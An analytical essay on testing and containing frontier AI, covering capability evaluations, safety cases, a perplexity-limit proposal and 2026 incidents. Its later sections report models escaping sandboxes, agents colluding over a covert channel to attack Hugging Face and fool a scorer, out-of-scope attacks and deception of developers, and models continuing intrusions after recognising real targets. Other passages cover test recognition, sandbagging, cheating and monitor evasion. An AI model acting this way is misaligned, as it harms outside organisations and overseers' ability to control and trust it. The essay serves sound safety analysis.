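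In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that controlling a superintelligence is an engineering problem with some of the worst features of nuclear power. A nuclear reaction sustains itself, it can change faster than operators can respond, and a difference of less than one percent in *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, separates a steady reaction from an explosive one. Physicists understand all of this precisely, but a reactor at Chernobyl still exploded in 1986. AI developers understand their systems far less well, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to do worse.

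The Chicago pile supports their description of the margin. Delayed neutrons gave Fermi minutes to react instead of seconds. AI developers have not identified a similar delay that would slow a system that began to improve itself, although the time needed to train a new model or obtain chips might do so. The history of reactors gives less support to their argument about *first* systems. The first reactor was one of the safest ever built. The Chernobyl accident happened more than forty years later, at a large plant with known design flaws, after operators had disabled safety systems to run a test. This fits the worry that the critical try may come with a later, more familiar system, when people have stopped taking precautions.

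Both comparisons also leave out cases that support the other side. LeCun doesn't dwell on machines that spread, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't dwell on biologists who feared a plague and found nothing. History is long enough that almost anyone can find a precedent for their view. The six cases in the table were also selected, three that went well and three that went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often first versions do harm.

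Survival also distorts the record. If an earlier technology had killed everybody, nobody would be here to record it, so the absence of such cases is only weak evidence that world-ending risks are rare. Smaller disasters leave plenty of witnesses, so we can still learn something from the record about first versions that kill dozens or thousands.

The most important limit of these comparisons is that none of the earlier technologies could plan. The worm kept following its instructions even when they were ruining its chances of going unnoticed. Lithium-7 surprised the designers of Castle Bravo, but it would have behaved the same way in any earlier experiment with neutrons that fast, so a good enough measurement would have revealed the danger. Fermi could trust his readings at layer 54 because the pile could not change its behavior to mislead him. An AI system that knows what its testers are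 looking for might produce reassuring results until the point at which it becomes dangerous.

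## How do testers judge whether a new system is dangerous?

Testers give an AI system tasks that stand in for a real harm and see how far it gets, a method they call dangerous-capability evaluation. They can't let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, and they have no instrument that measures the danger directly, as Fermi's counters measured the reaction that worried him. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said beforehand that a model needs stronger safeguards.

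### From a named harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company reached its verdict on GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack computers. The harm it wanted to prevent was severe damage from attacks on important, well-protected systems, and it had broken that harm down into two abilities. A model with either of them meets the "Critical" threshold:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that use them, without human help.
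- It can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which requires a model to write working attacks for known flaws. Astra got a perfect score, but it may have read about those flaws during its training. OpenAI therefore put together a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

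Human experts led further trials against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer once the browser opened a certain file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user account to complete control.

OpenAI's V8 results come from the version of Astra available to approved security workers, because testing the ordinary version would mainly have measured how often it refused. Testers can also draw out a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, by giving it better tools, more time or extra training on similar tasks.

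No test score corresponds to the threshold of "many well-protected critical systems", so OpenAI had to judge whether these successes met it. On 1 September it decided that they did, and that Astra needed stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

An outside company's tests also found a large increase in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol succeeded at 14%, 15% and 17%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so a model can cross a company's highest threshold and still fail all of a tester's hardest challenges.

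### When doubt is enough

On 7 August, more than three weeks before its verdict, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it tightened its controls anyway. The precaution made sense because proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. Performing a task once shows that the model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or that it is hiding what it can do. A model will often have a dangerous ability for some time before anyone demonstrates it, and a developer that waits for proof will have weak safeguards during that time.

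The consequences of a mistake matter too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extra safeguards would cost a developer $50 million in delays and lost sales, and would prevent $10 billion of expected damage if the model had a dangerous ability. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model has the ability is above 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion). Nobody can estimate these harms so precisely, but the calculation shows why a developer might act on a danger it thinks unlikely.

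Anthropic reasons similarly about chemical and biological weapons. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help expert teams make new kinds, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under an earlier version of these rules, it had not established that the model could give beginners such help, but it applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out.

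In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Outsiders would find this judgement hard to check because speeding up an expert team and enabling it to make something new differ by degree, and the company has to decide where the boundary lies.

Whether a developer can rule out an ability depends on the quality of its tests as well as on the model. A company with very poor tests could hardly rule anything out, so a finding of "cannot rule out" is a good reason for caution but only moderate evidence that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's September verdict is much stronger evidence, because Astra had written working attacks by then.

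### Arguing that a system is too weak

A developer that wants to run a system without strict safeguards needs to argue that it is safe. Engineers in several industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments about AI into four kinds, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. Someone could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm could vouch for the diamond's safety, as a trusted AI adviser might vouch for another AI (deference).

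Inability, control and trustworthiness correspond to a missing ability, a missing opportunity and a missing reason to do harm. People who expect the first general system to be too weak for a catastrophe are making an inability argument. In full, it requires six claims:

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has listed the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm if nobody restricted them.
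2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any system able to carry out those plans could also do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers train it on examples of people doing them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing while it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at thinking of attacks compared with the users and the system itself.

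In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the fear is that AI systems will earn money and copy themselves across the internet until they have real power. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A system that can't open an account presumably can't run a business, but passing the task doesn't show that a system is dangerous, because it might still be hopeless at business.

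*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, works through the same kind of argument for cyberattacks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version based on red lines, which are abilities the system must not have, but doesn't claim that such a case would be sound even for near-future systems. The sixth step is probably the weakest, because a red team can't prove that it has thought of everything, and a system that plans better than its testers could find something they missed.

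For this reason an inability argument needs a margin of safety, with the system well short of the dangerous level. Suppose an attack would take an expert 40 hours, and the best model can manage 10-hour tasks. If that length doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK institute once estimated for hacking tasks, new models will close the gap in two doublings, or 9.4 months. But if a customer finds a way of running the existing model that doubles the length of the tasks it can manage, one of those doublings happens at once. The margin has to cover everything that might improve before the next assessment.

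Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be strong for weak systems but won't work for very capable ones. They expect a system able to automate half of all mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as making enough money online to keep copying itself. General AI, as most people define it, would be at least that capable, so a developer could hardly argue that its first general system was incapable of serious harm. The developer would have to rely on controls or on the system's good behavior.

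Clymer and colleagues count thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage as a catastrophe. Irreversible harm to humanity is much harder to cause, so the demonstration view could still be right about that kind of harm. A first general system might fail the ordinary inability argument, which says that a system can't cause a catastrophe, and still be too weak to harm humanity irreversibly. However, no test directly measures whether a system could do so.

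Even a narrow claim that an AI system can't do something can be hard to establish. In mid-2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the AI models of the time, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (more than double).

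So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Its result is mildly reassuring about beginners who used mid-2025 models, but it is a poor guide to what beginners could do with the much stronger models of late 2026 and no guide to what experts could do.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a government body that tests companies' models. To test hacking ability, it builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model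 to finish, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Chance could easily produce that difference. But the newer version was probably better, because it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

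Both networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for corporate, management and research systems and automatic protection on its machines. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems, but it didn't plant a way in or tell them how to do it.

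AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would rarely succeed 12 times in a row.

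The testers accidentally helped the models by setting up the network's router wrongly. The models could then reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warning that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

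We can learn a lot from these results about whether a model can plan an attack without a human, because it has to find its own way through a carefully built network. Whether it could get through unnoticed is a separate question, and a more important one for anyone worried about a system that has to stay hidden for months.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In all of these tests, testers told the model to attack, so the results measure its ability. To find out whether a model is inclined to attack without permission, testers give it a legitimate task, leave a forbidden shortcut open and see whether the model takes the shortcut.

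OpenAI built a test of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running at the time. It left some tempting targets in the surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. (The 48% for Sol in OpenAI's launch announcement seems to come from a similar test.)

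Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that AISI found the opposite in a different simulation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts harmful code into software that other people will install. With the filters that normally block such activity switched off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

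The two results are compatible. OpenAI counted attempted attacks, while AISI's headline figure is for completed ones, which require skill as well as inclination. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. Sol would complete an attack in 6% of runs and Astra in nearly 30%, although they were equally inclined to attack. Some of the gap AISI found may therefore reflect Astra's greater skill, though AISI also said that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate.

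The two tests also put Astra in different situations. OpenAI designed its test around an incident it had already studied, and AISI's result is consistent with the worry that Astra learned to respect limits only in situations like that one. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside that scope.

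A model can also score zero in testing and still misbehave in use. If it misbehaves in none of 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Testers can easily mistake evidence of what a system can do for evidence of what it is inclined to do. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, but largely in tests where it had instructed them to try. Those tests are evidence that the models can evade monitoring, but not that they would do so without instructions.

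### How tests miss things

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and the amount of computation that testers allow can make a large difference. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) so that it can compare models over time. It allowed up to 100 million in its network tests, and thinks recent models would do even better with more.

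A low limit on computation is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it is a bad basis for arguing that a system can't do something dangerous, because an attacker with money will buy more. AISI regards even its Zero Energy results as a minimum, and expects better software around the model, bigger budgets or a human helper to improve them.

Assessments also go out of date. A newer version of Mythos Preview, released under the same name, did better than the one AISI had assessed shortly before. AISI concluded that notable jumps in ability don't always require a new model. An assessment therefore applies to a particular version used in a particular way, and a developer that keeps training the model has to repeat it.

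Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks contains only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low limit on tokens. Once a model can do everything on the list, testers know only that it is at least that good. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work, had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave three different time horizons for the model and did not consider them robust.

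When models cheat on tests, their scores are harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model gets the answer by a trick, testers may overestimate its skill at the task. But they may underestimate the danger if they just count the run as a failure, because finding a way round the rules also takes skill.

The most awkward problem is that models can recognise a test. During one experimental training run, a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. AISI also tried to remove the obvious clues from a sealed test environment, but an AI agent allowed to explore it still worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of its staff and a partial history of its research.

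Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests at random, testers will measure a rate of about 8%, which is close enough to be useful. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 1%. But recognition is unlikely to be random. A model may be best at recognising the tests that offer a tempting chance to do harm. The measured rate could then be near zero even if the model recognised few tests overall.

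A model that believes it is in a simulation may also do things it would not do to real people, so AISI's 29.2% could be too high. AISI called this the main limitation of its test. Still, after reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, it thought Astra might try the same thing outside a simulation.

A model that recognises a test of ability may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on examples of people doing the task can bring out the hidden skill. But Clymer and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced model might resist such training, and that nobody understands very well when the method works. Sandbagging is less of a worry in hacking tests of the models of 2026, which have done better than their testers predicted.

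### Pachocki's perplexity proposal

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a harm that somebody has thought of. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed tracking a number whose value doesn't depend on anyone having identified the harm. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later training teaches the model to converse, reason at length or use tools, but mostly draws on what it learned in pretraining.

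To measure how well a model predicts, researchers test it on text it did not see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and a lower value means better prediction. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity.) If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-perplexity is (0.105 + 0.693 + 2.303) / 3, or about 1.03. If it gives the last one 0.2 instead, the average falls to about 0.80.

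OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code. The middle column below gives the typical probability of the correct token, calculated as *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
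| About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects more transformative abilities |

Small differences per token add up over a long text. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is a difference of 0.23 per token, or 23 over 100 tokens, so the better model gives the correct sequence a probability about ten billion times as high.

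OpenAI could track the number for years, but Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. One reason is that an average doesn't show which predictions have improved. The decisive step in a proof may be only a few tokens among thousands, so a model can get much better at such steps while its average barely changes. Another reason is that some abilities from pretraining don't show until later training brings them out, as happened with GPT-4's reasoning. TheZvi quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. Fermi took similar measurements as his pile grew, but he knew which value was critical.

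Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he says developers may not be testing for it. He wants them to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have people attack the safety cases by the time anyone first uses the models. He also proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. An agreed limit would have an advantage over tests of particular skills because developers can measure prediction during pretraining, before they teach the model to use tools. They would therefore know they were approaching the limit before they had a finished system.

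Pachocki raises several objections himself, and the most serious is that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without improving its score. TheZvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although reasoning models arrived in between. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into later training, where the limit doesn't apply.

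Google DeepMind researchers have argued that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, a model might copy 10,000 digits and be certain of every correct digit except the last, to which it gives one chance in a thousand. Its log-perplexity would be about 0.0007, which is almost perfect, but it would nearly always get the last digit wrong.

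Comparing companies is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft showed that it is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same sample with the same tokens. The model got 0.819, close to the result for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might measure prediction per byte of text instead, so that differences in tokens wouldn't matter. They would still need test data that no company had trained on. Ord has said that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be partly an artifact of measurement. TheZvi doubts this, but notes that the test sample is small.

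Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in ability. If he is right, evenly spaced limits on the score would become less cautious as models improved.

The political difficulties may be harder to solve. Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals would accept a cap, especially Anthropic and the developers who publish their models for anyone to run. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of particular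 abilities, though TheZvi complains that the company has not named an alternative measure.

Perplexity seems more useful as a warning sign than as a way to judge whether a model is dangerous. A sharp fall in the score would be a good reason to test a model more carefully and restrict it more tightly, even before anyone had identified a new danger. Given what happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a flat score would not justify being less careful. There may be little time to agree on a limit, since OpenAI's chart already includes an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

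## Can a new system be contained while it is tested?

Testing a system requires running it, so testing a dangerous system can itself be dangerous. Developers try to contain the system by running it where it can reach outside networks, machines or people only in ways the developers allow. In such an environment, called a sandbox, a model can attack a copy of a company's network without touching the real one.

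Containment removes one of the three conditions for serious harm, the opportunity. It is attractive for a first-of-its-kind system because it should work even if the developer doesn't yet know what the system can do or is inclined to do. If containment were perfect, the immediate-danger view would be wrong about training and testing, and the danger would begin only with internal use.

### Boxes and oracles

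In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats containment as a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do rather than what it wants. He describes four methods:

- Boxing confines the system physically, or limits the information that can pass in and out.
- Incentive methods put the system in a situation where cooperating with people is the best way to get what it wants.
- Stunting holds back its abilities, for example by giving it slower hardware or less information.
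- Tripwires are automatic checks that shut the system down if it does something suspicious.

Bostrom thought capability control could help only temporarily, because people would eventually want to use the system and would then have to rely on its aims.

Two years earlier, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined a strict form of boxing, in which an Oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this was hard to make safe. Somebody has to read the answers, and a very clever system might use them to persuade the reader to let it out. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* lists such social engineering among the problems they discuss, along with physical security and which questions are safe to ask.

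A system is harder to contain when its answers are more useful, because they give it more influence over the world. Suppose an oracle can only choose one of 1,024 answers that people wrote beforehand, which is ten bits of information. People can check every answer before they switch it on. It could tell them which of a thousand known drugs to try first, and the worst it could do is choose badly. To design a new drug, it would need to write freely. Even if each character of a 3,000-character page carried only one bit, there would be about 10⁹⁰³ possible pages, too many to check in advance.

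A later proposal is meant to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate its readers. A random device determines whether anyone will see an answer. If nobody will, a machine scores the answer once the truth is known. The oracle is rewarded only for these unseen answers, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader. This could work for predicting tomorrow's share prices, but it is harder to apply to a question such as how to cure a disease, because a machine can't score the answer unless somebody tries the cure.

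The same trade-off is sharper in tests of hacking ability. Testers learn more by giving a model a computer and letting it try an attack than by asking it to describe one, but the model then needs software and sometimes a network. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave some test environments limited ways to browse the web or install software. It later said its controls had balanced security and utility.

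### The impossibility argument

Some researchers think that no amount of care could guarantee containment. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues base this claim on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

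Alfonseca and colleagues generously assume that people can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. To contain a superintelligence, the strategies would still have to recognise which programs are harmful. The argument that they can't always do this goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has a harm checker, which takes any program and its input and always says correctly whether running it would harm people.
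2. Take any program whose behavior you want to know about. Write a second program that first simulates it harmlessly and then, if the simulation ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people only if the first one stops.
4. The harm checker's verdict on the second program therefore tells you whether the first one stops. Since you could do this with every program, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so the harm checker can't exist.

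The proof rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result doesn't prevent an algorithm from giving the right answer for *some* programs. For example, a program that only prints one number will clearly stop. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones. A developer also needs to secure only one system on its own machines, not every possible program.

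This reply is weaker in practice than in theory, because today's models are enormous networks and nobody can prove much about them. A cautious checker might therefore reject every useful model.

A better reply is that containment doesn't require predicting what a program will do. A computer with no connection to any other machine can't send an email, whatever it is running. If a timer cuts the power after an hour, every program on the computer stops, including those that would otherwise run forever. But people who read the output still have to predict whether acting on it would be harmful, which is also where the oracle was weakest.

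In the failures of 2026, which were unrelated to the halting problem, people left connections open by mistake, kept useful connections that turned out to have flaws, and sometimes did not stop a test when an alarm went off.

### Barriers that gave way

The first escape came after Anthropic told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave its test environment. In early April, according to *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), the model emailed Sam Bowman, who wrote the company's bumpers plan, to say that it was on the internet. It also published details of how it had got out, without being asked.

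Nobody has reported any damage from this test. The escape shows that the snapshot could defeat its barrier, but it is little evidence of the snapshot's inclinations, because the snapshot was following instructions. The publication is more worrying because it went beyond the task and could have helped other people or systems exploit the same weakness.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped without anyone asking them to while the company was testing several models on ExploitGym. Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires an agent to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

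According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They had reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had let them access because they needed it for their work.

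Early reports said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. In July Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how they would be scored. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read about ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve that way, so they wanted to find out how the scorer worked and then fool it.

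OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

At least some of the agents did think of this as cheating, although Fortune suggested that the models may not have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that recognised it was attacking an outside company, called this arguably unauthorised, and continued because of its goal. Some other agents refused to take part. But METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

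According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into another outside service and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said none of its customers' data was affected. This would be a serious crime if a person did it, but the companies could repair the damage.

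OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents beforehand. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, the company took the affected service offline after agents took control of it. It made repairs and restarted the tests two days later without understanding how much the agents had been communicating. In Bostrom's terms, the tripwires worked, but they did not trigger an automatic shutdown, and people decided to continue.

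OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed both the models and its own precautions. Training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and the agents hardly ever gave up on impossible tasks. They also adopted goals from one another. During these tests, OpenAI did not use its tools for monitoring the models' written reasoning. It estimates that the tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the tools while studying the incident.

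METR's account is more independent but also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the model mainly responsible. They read about 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information, though the investigators reported no important removals beyond those they noted.

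The incident counts against Carlsmith's idea of denying AI agents unmonitored channels, which he expected to work even on somewhat superhuman systems. The July 2026 agents were not generally superhuman, yet they built a channel out of a service meant for something else. They then divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, though the agents often got in one another's way. OpenAI thinks the behavior grew out of training agents to work in teams, which developers have good commercial reasons to continue.

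### Barriers that were missing

The July break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

In all six cases, testers had asked the model to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. They had also told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

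Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of business data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* adds that the model deleted records, though Anthropic's July account mentions no deletion.

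Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that system to get further into the company's systems. In its reasoning, the model had correctly noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then rejected that possibility, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

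The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic concluded that these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models were doing their assigned task under a false belief. That explains much of what happened, but it doesn't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after it no longer held that belief. Anthropic said its newest model behaved best, but rightly added that three unrelated incidents are not a controlled comparison. At OpenAI, an internal research model played the main part in the attack and the already released GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller one, so newer models don't always behave better.

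Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That would be a very good record for most purposes, but if a system is capable of irreversible harm, a single escape might be enough for it to cause that harm.

In these cases, the models acted as if they were in a test when they weren't, and may have behaved worse as a result. The usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Telling a model that nothing around it is real makes a test more informative, but it also removes a reason for restraint if the barrier fails.

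A fourth Anthropic case became public in September. Hindustan Times reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside party's system and read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort failed.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular had also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and that all three disclosed hacking incidents during those tests. (The Hugging Face attack was separate and happened in OpenAI's own tests.) The tests were meant to measure the models' hacking skills in closed environments, but the models could reach the internet, and some broke into outside websites and computer systems. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the company had not set up its isolation correctly and that the models had not got past any working safeguards. He said the fix was simple and took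 less than a day.

Lahav has released few technical details, so it is hard to draw conclusions about the Meta and Google models in particular. But the cases do show a weakness in how the industry tests its models. Although outside testing is supposed to provide an independent check, four rival developers relied on the same contractor, and its mistake exposed all of them.

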